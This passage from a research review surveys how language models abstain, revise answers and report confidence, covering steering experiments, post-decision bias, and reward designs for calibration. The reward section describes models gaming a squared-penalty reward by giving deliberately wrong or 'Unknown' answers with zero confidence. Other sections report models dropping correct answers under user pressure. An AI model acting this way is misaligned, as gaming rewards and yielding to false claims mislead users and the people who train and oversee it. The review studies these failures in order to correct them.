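To test whether this information affects behaviour, Kumaran computed the average difference in Gemma 4's hidden states between answers with high and low stated confidence, and a similar difference for answer probability. In the layers that best predicted abstention, these two directions partly overlapped (cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48). Kumaran removed the overlap and added what was left of each direction to the hidden state at the moment of decision. Pushing towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more often, while pushing towards high stated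 confidence had a smaller, opposite effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 withdrew only about 15% of its answers to begin with. The part specific to answer probability also changed how often the model abstained.

So the decision depends on something in the hidden states that accompanies stated confidence and is at least partly separate from answer probability. The experiment can't show whether this is readiness or a mistaken estimate of correctness, since either should affect the decision. It also covers only one model. In Gemma 3, the two directions were so similar that Kumaran didn't try to separate them.

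### Changing confidence to change abstention

In an earlier study, Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that confidence affects abstention. They asked models 1,000 factual questions with and without an option to abstain. Without the option, GPT-4o got 63.7% right. With it, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, an improvement of only about five percentage points. Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for answer probability, but it was worse than answer probability at separating right from wrong answers.

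For the causal test, they steered Gemma 3 27B with a vector built from questions it had answered correctly. To get the vector, they took the average hidden state for answers the model strongly preferred to abstaining and subtracted the average for answers it only narrowly preferred. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of new questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push.

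The size of this effect leaves little doubt that the direction influences abstention. It is less clear that the direction represents confidence in the answer, because the vector came from a prompt that offered abstention. It may partly represent a preference for answering over abstaining. Kumaran's later experiment is better on this point, because its vectors came from a prompt that did not mention abstaining.

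Kumaran and colleagues also attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. They measured the shift as the change in the probability of the top answer minus the change in the probability of the abstention option. Under greedy decoding, the model abstains when the abstention option is more probable than the top answer, so this measure comes close to restating whether the model abstains, and the 67% figure is less informative than it sounds.

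In a final experiment, they changed the threshold and left the hidden states alone. They told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated percentage, which they varied from 0 to 100. Both this percentage and the answer probability from the first round predicted abstention. For GPT-4o, the stated threshold $T$ at which the model was equally likely to answer and to abstain was roughly

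$$T = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

where $C$ is the answer probability in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T = C$. At an answer probability of 80%, GPT-4o already abstained half the time when the stated threshold was only 46%. The slope was 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3, so models with similar confidence can follow the same instruction very differently. Gemma 3 also needed a different prompt, which the researchers chose from 20 versions because it produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

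### Graded readiness or an all-or-none state

A model could abstain because its readiness to answer, which varies by degree, falls below a threshold, or because it enters an all-or-none internal state. The best evidence for an all-or-none state comes from Gemma 4's hidden states just after the answer. Kumaran measured the positions of 2,000 hidden states along the direction that the probe used to predict the decision. They formed two groups about three standard deviations apart, which Kumaran calls a "near-categorical" signal. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withdrew. In Gemma 3, the groups were 2.2 standard deviations apart.

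This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kumaran found the direction by training a probe to separate those two groups. If the 2,000 answers included some used in training, the probe could have produced the two groups by memorising those answers. Even if the groups are real, they could exist because most of the questions were either easy or hard for the model, rather than because of attractors.

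Models seem to abstain gradually less often as the probability of their answer rises. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain at a confidence of about 77%. As its confidence rose from 57% to 97%, its chance of abstaining fell only from 73% to 27%. They describe this as a soft transition rather than an all-or-nothing rule.

But a sharp threshold can still produce a shallow curve. GPT-4o answered without random sampling, so the curve shows that the model answered some questions and abstained on others when its measured confidence was about the same, not how often it would abstain if asked the same question repeatedly. If the model applies a strict cutoff to an internal quantity that answer probability measures only roughly, the measured curve will be smooth. Averaging over rats' decision times made a sudden commitment look gradual in much the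 same way.

The steering results fit a graded quantity somewhat better. Gemma 3's abstention rate fell almost in a straight line as Kumaran and colleagues moved from the strongest push towards low confidence to the strongest push towards high confidence. If the hidden states had formed two tight groups far from the threshold, weak pushes should have changed few decisions and a stronger push should have changed many at once. The steady fall suggests that the questions lay at a range of distances from the threshold. However, the line is an average over 11 layers, which could have smoothed out a sudden change at any one of them.

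## Revising an answer after giving it

After a model answers, a user may object or offer new evidence. Having answered shouldn't change how the model weighs that evidence, because making a choice adds no information about which option is right. People, however, do weigh evidence differently after they choose.

### Treating a choice as a fact

In an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon, people watched moving dots and said whether the dots' overall direction lay to the left or right of a reference mark. On 30% of trials, they then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates were too far from the mark, toward the side they had just chosen.

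Stocker and Simoncelli (2008), in *A Bayesian Model of Conditioned Perception*, explain this bias by comparing these people with an ideal observer. If $m$ is the noisy measurement, $s$ the true direction and $h_i$ the two hypotheses "left" and "right", the ideal observer keeps both hypotheses open:

$$p(s \mid m) = \sum_i p(s \mid m, h_i)\,p(h_i \mid m)$$

Stocker and Simoncelli propose that after choosing, people set the probability of the chosen side to 1 and the other side to 0. Suppose that after a measurement, the possible directions follow a normal distribution centred 2° to the right of the mark, with a standard deviation of 5°. The best estimate is 2°. An observer who has chosen "right" and rules out every leftward direction will estimate 4.8°. This observer no longer has to keep track of the rejected hypothesis, but the estimate is biased.

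Luu and Stocker (2018), in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, found the same bias when people judged the tilt of a set of lines. In another version of the task, they told people, always correctly, which side of the boundary the tilt was on, so people should have ruled out the other side. People's estimates showed nearly the same bias as when they had judged the side themselves, which suggests that they treated their own fallible judgments as facts.

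*Categorical judgments do not modify sensory representations in working memory* suggests that making a choice changes how people interpret the evidence, not how they remember it. Confidence can follow the same bias. In *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, Caziot and Mamassian (2021) shifted people's perception in two ways and found that confidence shifted along with people's reports. People could judge how reliable a percept was but not how biased it was.

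### An example with odds

Suppose the odds are 3:2 in favour of A, a probability of 0.60, so the observer chooses A. New evidence then favours B by 2:1. Correct updating multiplies the odds by one half:

$$\frac{3}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{3}{4}, \qquad P(A) = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

The observer should now switch to B. But suppose that choosing A had raised its odds to 4:1. The same evidence would then lower them only to 2:1, a probability of 0.67, so the observer would keep A.

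If the original odds were calibrated, A is right in only 43% of such cases, so the observer is overconfident by 24 percentage points even though it weighed the new evidence correctly. It would switch to B only if the evidence for B were stronger than 4:1, although anything stronger than 3:2 should be enough. In Stocker and Simoncelli's model, the odds for the chosen side become infinite, so no evidence could reverse them.

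### How an attractor network changes its mind

An attractor also resists opposing evidence, but strong enough evidence can overcome it. In *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making*, Albantakis and Deco (2011) used a version of Wang's circuit to simulate an experiment in which people reported the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards one of two targets. The dots disappeared as soon as the hand moved, but people still sometimes turned towards the other target partway, which made them more accurate overall.

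These people could change their minds without seeing anything new because some evidence was still travelling through the brain when the hand began to move. Albantakis and Deco allowed 380 milliseconds for this evidence to arrive. In their simulated network, the first decision came when one population of neurons reached 44 spikes per second, and the decision changed if the other population reached the same rate within those 380 milliseconds.

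Changes of mind were common enough only when the two populations received a strong shared input. This input brought the network close to the point where another attractor appears, in which both populations fire at moderately high rates. Near that point, the network is slow to leave the balanced state. The threshold of 44 spikes per second also lay roughly on the boundary of the winning basin, so the network could reach the threshold without being firmly inside the basin. A fluctuation about as large as the one behind the first decision could then reverse it. With a weaker shared input, changes of mind were much rarer. Once the network was deep inside a basin, only a very strong fluctuation could get it out.

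The first decision in such a trial isn't yet answer commitment. The simulation shows that attractors are compatible with changes of mind. It isn't strong evidence for attractors, because Albantakis and Deco adjusted the network to fit the behaviour, and a drift-diffusion model with a second threshold can explain the same experiment. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, a later model reverses its decision without any further evidence, but only when its uncertainty is high.

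### Showing or hiding the first answer

It is hard to measure people's confidence in a choice without them remembering that they made it, but an experimenter can delete a language model's answer from the text. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* to separate the effect of having answered from the effect of the evidence.

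The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, which had to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They recorded the probability it gave its answer, corrected by temperature scaling. A second prompt then repeated the exchange, either showing the model's answer or replacing it with "xx". This prompt also included advice attributed to another language model, which agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blanked out. It also stated the adviser's accuracy, between 50% and 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set its advice and accuracy freely. Gemma then answered the question again.

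Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When advice opposed the first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Without advice, Gemma never changed its answer when the first one was visible.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal observer who combines the original confidence with the adviser's stated accuracy. The table shows the average difference. Positive values indicate overconfidence.

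| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Agrees | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Opposes | −0.300 | +0.086 |

Showing Gemma its own answer raised its confidence by 0.21, although the answer added no new evidence. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model uses the visible answer as a clue to the evidence behind it, as in a second-order account of confidence. But Gemma can also recompute its preference from the question, so it would be counting the same evidence twice, which is the error in the odds example.

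GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer when they could see it. Welch and colleagues found a similar effect in a newer model, Qwen3-VL 8B, on 200 visual mathematics problems. They asked the model to reason and answer again with its earlier reasoning and answer still in the conversation. After one round, the probability of its answer was close to 1.

### Too much weight on opposition

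Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have changed the ideal observer's, compared with 1.1 times for agreeing advice. In the odds example, a recommendation of B from an adviser who is right two-thirds of the time is 2:1 evidence for B, so an ideal observer's confidence in A would fall from 0.60 to 0.43. A drop 2.58 times as large would take it to 0.16.

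The points at which Gemma switched answers show the same overreaction. With two options, an ideal observer switches when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the observer's confidence in its first answer.

| Adviser's accuracy | Ideal switching point | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should count for nothing.

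Gemma's switching rate fell steeply around these points, a drop Kumaran and colleagues call "cliff-like". A drop this steep doesn't require an all-or-none mechanism. They calculated confidence after dividing the logits by 3.3, but Gemma drew its answers from the undivided logits, so small differences in measured confidence corresponded to large differences in its choices. If opposing advice only subtracted a fixed amount from the log-odds, the slope at a confidence of 0.77 would be $3.3/(0.77 \times 0.23)$, or about 19. The measured slopes were between 12 and 19.

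Kumaran and colleagues estimate that Gemma still gave opposing advice twice the proper weight when its answer was visible. They subtracted the average boost in confidence from seeing the answer, which is a rough correction because confidence can't rise above 1. The boost and the overweighting are errors that partly cancel, so the fairly small average error of 0.086 in this condition doesn't mean Gemma weighed the evidence well.

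The overreaction counts against a simple lock-in account, in which a model that has settled on an answer becomes insensitive to later input, as the rats did in Luo and colleagues' study. Gemma kept a visible answer when nobody objected, but changed it in 39% of cases when someone did. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made the models too deferential, but they add that simple deference should also have inflated the effect of agreement, and they found no such inflation.

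### An internal attractor or the words in the text

An answer could persist because the network's internal state holds it in place, as in Wang's circuit, or because the model rereads it in the text. Hiding the answer helps separate these explanations. The model's weights and the question stay the same, so any preference the model recomputes from them should return. A stable wrong answer could therefore come back every time. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, confidence returned almost exactly to its original level and the extra 0.21 disappeared, so the extra confidence depended on the answer being visible.

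The reverse test is to insert an answer that the model never chose. If persistence comes from the process of choosing, an inserted answer should have no effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes such a test on six instruction-tuned models. The researchers presented each option of a multiple-choice question as the answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's. On average, the models were 0.16 to 0.27 more confident in the same option when it appeared in their own turn, depending on how the researchers asked. Most of these options were wrong, so the models can't have chosen them all.

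Moving the answer to the user's turn also improved calibration, but only one option in four was correct, so lowering every rating would have improved it too.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, looked at how an inserted answer affects the hidden states of 22 models. Each model saw a yes/no question such as "Is chess a sport?", followed by a "Yes" or "No" that Armstrong had put in the model's turn, and then a different question about the same thing. The two versions of the conversation differed in exactly one token. Armstrong measured how far that token shifted the second answer:

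$$\kappa = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{Yes}) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{No})$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds of "Yes" to the second question. Armstrong then removed a single direction from the hidden states, the average difference between the states for "Yes" and "No". This left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left most of it.

So the earlier answer acts through an internal state, but the model computes that state from the text. The state doesn't simply favour repetition, because for some pairs of questions a "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely. In one model, changing only the system prompt reversed how the network used the direction. The questions were mostly about opinions and came from a simulated survey, so the experiment doesn't show how an inserted answer affects confidence in a fact.

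The visible text only partly explains the effect, because the models also respond to whose answer it is. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, it changed that answer in 33.2% of cases, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). Gemma also wasn't just copying, since on the trivial task of picking the even number out of two, it changed an inserted wrong answer in 74.5% of cases and its own right answer in only 8.8%. It still held on to visible answers when the prompt contained the facts it needed, so the effect doesn't depend on the prompt outweighing what the model learned in training.

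### After the pressure ends

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, studied what happens when a user argues for a wrong answer and then withdraws the claim. The main measure is the probability of that wrong answer $w$ after the withdrawal, compared with its probability in a conversation without any pressure:

$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(w) - p_{\text{clean}}(w)$$

Shnaidman calls this gap "hysteresis", a term for when a system's state depends on its history. On hard multiple-choice questions, the gap was still 0.66 for Mistral 7B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5 14B after the user had told the model to ignore the earlier pressure. A retraction, a stronger instruction to reset or a request to verify the answer restored the original behaviour in only two or three of 14 combinations of model and question set. Deleting the conversation restored it in all 14.

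An attractor can also produce hysteresis, but it keeps its state after the input is removed, whereas this effect lasted only while the text remained in the prompt. The perfect recovery after deletion is unsurprising, because a model with no other memory of the conversation will compute nearly the same thing from nearly the same prompt. The failed retractions are more informative, because they show that a false claim can keep influencing the model after the user retracts it.

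Deleting the history can be useful in practice. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Self-Blinding, in which a fresh copy of the model evaluates a decision before receiving any context that might bias it.

### Confidence while an answer changes

A model's stated confidence may be about the same before and after it changes its answer. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), repeating an assertion three times could make a model abandon a correct answer, but no model's average stated confidence changed by more than 0.079. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), however, stated confidence fell with each round of persuasion until the answer changed. The results are compatible if confidence in the old answer falls and the model then states high confidence in the new one. *Geometric Parrots* would miss that fall because it compares confidence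 only before and after.

Stated confidence is also a weak guide to which answers will change. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), several models debated questions from MMLU-Pro. Their initial confidence averaged 97.4 out of 100 for answers they kept, 96.4 for answers they reconsidered and 96.7 for answers they gave up to match the others.

People tend to become more accurate when they change their minds. Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues (2012), in *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind*, found this in 14 people judging moving dots, whether they had two options or four. When Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and two other models to reconsider their answers, the second answers were often less accurate overall than the first. People in the dot experiments may still have been processing evidence when they changed their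 minds, whereas a request to reconsider contains no evidence about the answer. The models were more likely to keep their right answers than their wrong ones, so whether a model kept its answer gave some indication of whether that answer was right.

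## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" earns as little as a confident error, so this training encourages guessing, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes. Any confidence the model reports doesn't affect the reward, so the training doesn't encourage it to report doubt.

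### A reward for honest reports

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) made the report count by subtracting its squared error from the reward. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

This is the Brier score again, so its expected value is smallest at $q = p$. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.70 and 0.29 for stating 0.99. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest reports get the best expected score.

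Used alone, this penalty has a loophole. An honest report costs $p(1-p)$, which is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues therefore kept the reward for right answers:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With an honest report, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model does best by giving its likeliest answer and stating that answer's true chance of being right.

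Under this reward, the best policy is to always give the most likely answer and report its chance of being correct as the confidence. Suppose two candidates have chances of 0.6 and 0.4. Always giving the first one with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average. Giving the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, each with an honest report, earns only $0.6 \times 0.36 + 0.4 \times 0.16 = 0.28$.

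### When a wrong answer pays

If the penalty has twice the weight of the reward for correctness, an honest report earns $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0, so the model does better by giving one whenever it would probably get the question wrong.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards. With the squared penalty alone, accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions. With the doubled penalty and a reward for right answers, accuracy on questions about texts with some passages missing was 53% for the easy questions and 10% for the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under a reward for right answers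 alone. With the same combination, accuracy collapsed on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed on another. Models that gave up sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That confidence is accurate, but such a model withholds some answers that had nearly an even chance of being right.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that all favour honest reports but differ in how harshly they punish slight overconfidence and slight underconfidence. Models trained with rewards that were lenient on overconfidence tended to end up more overconfident. So training can fail to produce honest reports even when honest reports would maximise the reward.

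### What the Brier reward improves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from some questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Accuracy was 62.1% with the combined reward and 63.0% when the model was rewarded only for right answers. The table compares the two models' stated confidence with three other measures for the model rewarded only for right answers. The new tasks are six other question sets.

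| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Stated, combined reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Separate 7B model trained to judge answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

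The fall in ECE is the less impressive result, because bucket collapse could also cause it. Brier score improved from 0.37 to 0.21, but reporting the same confidence for every answer would have achieved most of that, with a score of about 0.23. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, however, so after training the model's reports did distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

On the original task, answer probability ranked the answers slightly better than the trained reports did. Its calibration was poor, but a correction such as temperature scaling might have fixed that easily. Damani and colleagues compared only the uncorrected version. On the new tasks, the trained reports ranked answers better than all the alternatives.

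The trained model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Prompting the ordinary model to do the same reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the trained model's output raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Values the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only the reports that a model actually makes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. If a model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, training changes that value's logit in proportion to

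$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $\bar{u}$ is the average over all values. A value that the model states 1% of the time gets only a weak push, even if it would earn much more than the usual one.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, and the model's reported confidences stayed bunched at a few high values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They conclude that the model shifts its reports among a few values without learning to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That conclusion is too strong, because in their own tests the average AUROC across eight sets of mathematics problems was 0.82 after this training, up from 0.72 for the original model.

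To fix this, they fine-tune the model on examples from the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, its right responses get a target of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.1, so the average is still 0.2. They then select equal numbers of examples for every target value. Adding this stage raised AUROC on the mathematics problems from 0.82 to 0.86 and reduced ECE from 0.14 to 0.09. With only three labels (low, medium and high), the same procedure reached an AUROC of 0.80, so a finer scale was useful here.

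*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses the confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### Matching repeated samples

Another approach is to sample many answers to a question and train the model to state a confidence that matches either how often the samples agree or how often they are correct. Training on agreement doesn't require an answer key, but it teaches the model to state full confidence in the wrong answers it gives most consistently.

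In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on its own answers, with words such as "possibly" and "likely" added to reflect how consistent its samples are. They aim to change how the model expresses doubt without changing its answers. Training on hedged wording can also produce a useful signal of correctness. On one set of factual questions, Tao and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's wording indicated correctness better than numerical ratings or a measure based on the meanings of repeated samples.

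Li, He and colleagues combine the two targets in *From Sampling to Cognition*. They start with the share of right answers and adjust it for how varied the wrong ones are. Ten identical wrong answers get a target of 0.25, while ten different wrong answers get 0. The higher target may reflect a firmer belief, but it is a worse estimate of the chance of being right. Even so, on the kinds of questions used in training, Llama-3-8B did slightly better with the combined target than with the share of right answers alone (ECE 0.075 against 0.102, AUROC 0.64 against 0.61).

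### A failed experiment and its rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that reflected how often it would be right across ten sampled answers. Cacioli pre-registered the experiment, publicly filing the plan in advance, including the results that would count as failure. The training data came from 2,000 general-knowledge questions. The target confidence for each question ranged from 5% if none of its ten sampled answers were right to 95% if all ten were. To avoid teaching wrong answers, Cacioli planned to keep only the questions whose most common answer was right.

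| 1,000 new questions | Before training | Planned training | Training on all 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Reports near the maximum | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |

The planned training failed because the filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. Of the 1,107 questions left, 963 had a target of 95%, so a model could fit the data well by always reporting 95%.

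After seeing this result, Cacioli dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, including 729 with a target of 5%. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so learning the format alone did not produce the effect.

The rescued model's confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but it isn't calibrated. The model almost always reported 5% or 95% confidence. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave 5% confidence and 77.1% of those it gave 95%, so both levels were off by 17 or 18 percentage points. Replacing the two numbers with 22% and 77% would correct this without further training. The two levels probably come from the training data, since the model had been always right or always wrong on 85% of the questions in it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that this kind of training can produce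 graded confidence reports.

The model's accuracy also dropped by 7.5 percentage points. The training therefore changed its answers as well as its stated confidence, and some of the gain in AUROC may come from answers that are easier to judge. Wrong answers in the training data probably did not cause the drop, because accuracy fell just as far in the planned version, which excluded them.

Cacioli describes the method as compressing self-consistency into a single report and estimates that it recovers 77.5% of the information in ten samples. But the targets are counts of right answers, which require an answer key, while self-consistency measures only agreement among samples. A count of right answers predicts almost by definition whether another answer to the same question will be right, so its AUROC of 0.999 is not a fair measure of what a model could learn from agreement alone.

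On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions not used in training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. The shuffled model's accuracy stayed near the original level, but only 66 of its 498 answers were in a readable format, so it is a weak control for the accuracy gain. Cacioli calls the result exploratory, and it comes from one training run of one small model.

### Steering and prompting

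Researchers can also change how confident a model sounds without retraining it. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the hidden states that controls how much doubt a model's wording expresses. When a detector flags a likely error, they push the hidden states in this direction. They push harder the more the wording understates the model's uncertainty, as measured by the semantic entropy of repeated answers. The table shows averages over three sets of factual questions.

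| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Refusals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 22% | 32% → 26% | 19% → 28% | 49% → 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% → 29% | 47% → 35% | 8% → 21% | 45% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% → 35% | 48% → 43% | 16% → 22% | 36% → 35% |

Llama and Mistral made fewer confident errors. About two-thirds of the drop came from giving fewer wrong answers, mainly because the models refused more often, and the rest came from hedging. The wording also became a better guide to errors. In Llama, average expressed doubt rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on wrong answers but only from 0.17 to 0.20 on right ones.

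A direction found with one set of questions worked about as well on the other two sets, but random pushes also reduced confident errors. On the first set, random pushes cut Llama's rate of confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the chosen direction cut it to 19.0%. The gap between the two was much larger on the other sets.

Miao and Ungar steered models' numerical confidence reports towards their accuracy probe's estimate, which reduced ECE on mathematics problems from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. The method needs a separate run to report confidence, and they averaged 50 steered reports per question. They did not report AUROC, so the result doesn't show that steered reports better separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Showing the user the probe's estimate directly would be simpler, since steering only carries that estimate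 into the model's output.

Prompting is the cheapest option. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether prompts can make a model's wording match its internal uncertainty. For each claim $n$ in a response, they compare how decisive the wording sounds, $d_n$, with the share of repeated samples that support the claim, $s_n$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}|d_n - s_n|$$

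Asking models to express uncertainty helped little. Prompting them to reflect on their certainty and include it in the answer improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy sometimes reduced faithfulness. Faithfulness and calibration conflict when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because faithful wording would be firm and calibrated wording would be doubtful. Higher faithfulness therefore doesn't imply better calibration or discrimination.

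### Gains on new tasks

The next table shows how training affected the models' stated confidence on kinds of questions they had not trained on. The Qwen2.5 results come from Damani and colleagues, the Qwen3 results from Wang and colleagues, and the Llama and Mistral results from Li and colleagues.

| Model and training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, combined reward, factual questions | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
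| Qwen2.5-7B, combined reward, mathematics | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, combined reward, mathematics | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, balanced examples only | 0.47 → 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B, balanced examples, then combined reward | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, matching samples | 0.28 → 0.07 | 0.56 → 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B, matching samples | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.57 → 0.69 |

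Calibration improved in every case, though lowering every reported confidence would also have helped, because the models were overconfident. Discrimination usually improved too, but by less, and training Qwen3 only on balanced examples made it worse. The best AUROC was only 0.71.

Correcting a model's confidence reports after training takes less compute than training the model to give calibrated ones, and it leaves the answers unchanged. But correction can't help when the reports contain no information, as with the model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for right answers.

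A probe can estimate confidence without changing the model's answers, but it doesn't always do better than trained reports. In Cacioli's experiment, a probe on the last layer of the original Gemma had an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.774 for the trained reports, and using it would have avoided the loss of accuracy. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the probe did much worse than the trained reports.

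Their mathematics results suggest that the better choice depends on where the model will be used. The separate judging model had a higher AUROC than the trained reports on mathematics (0.78 versus 0.67) but a lower one on new tasks (0.55 versus 0.60). Fine-tuning the model on 500 worked examples before reinforcement learning raised the reports' AUROC to 0.78 on mathematics and 0.66 on new tasks, but reduced accuracy on the new tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.
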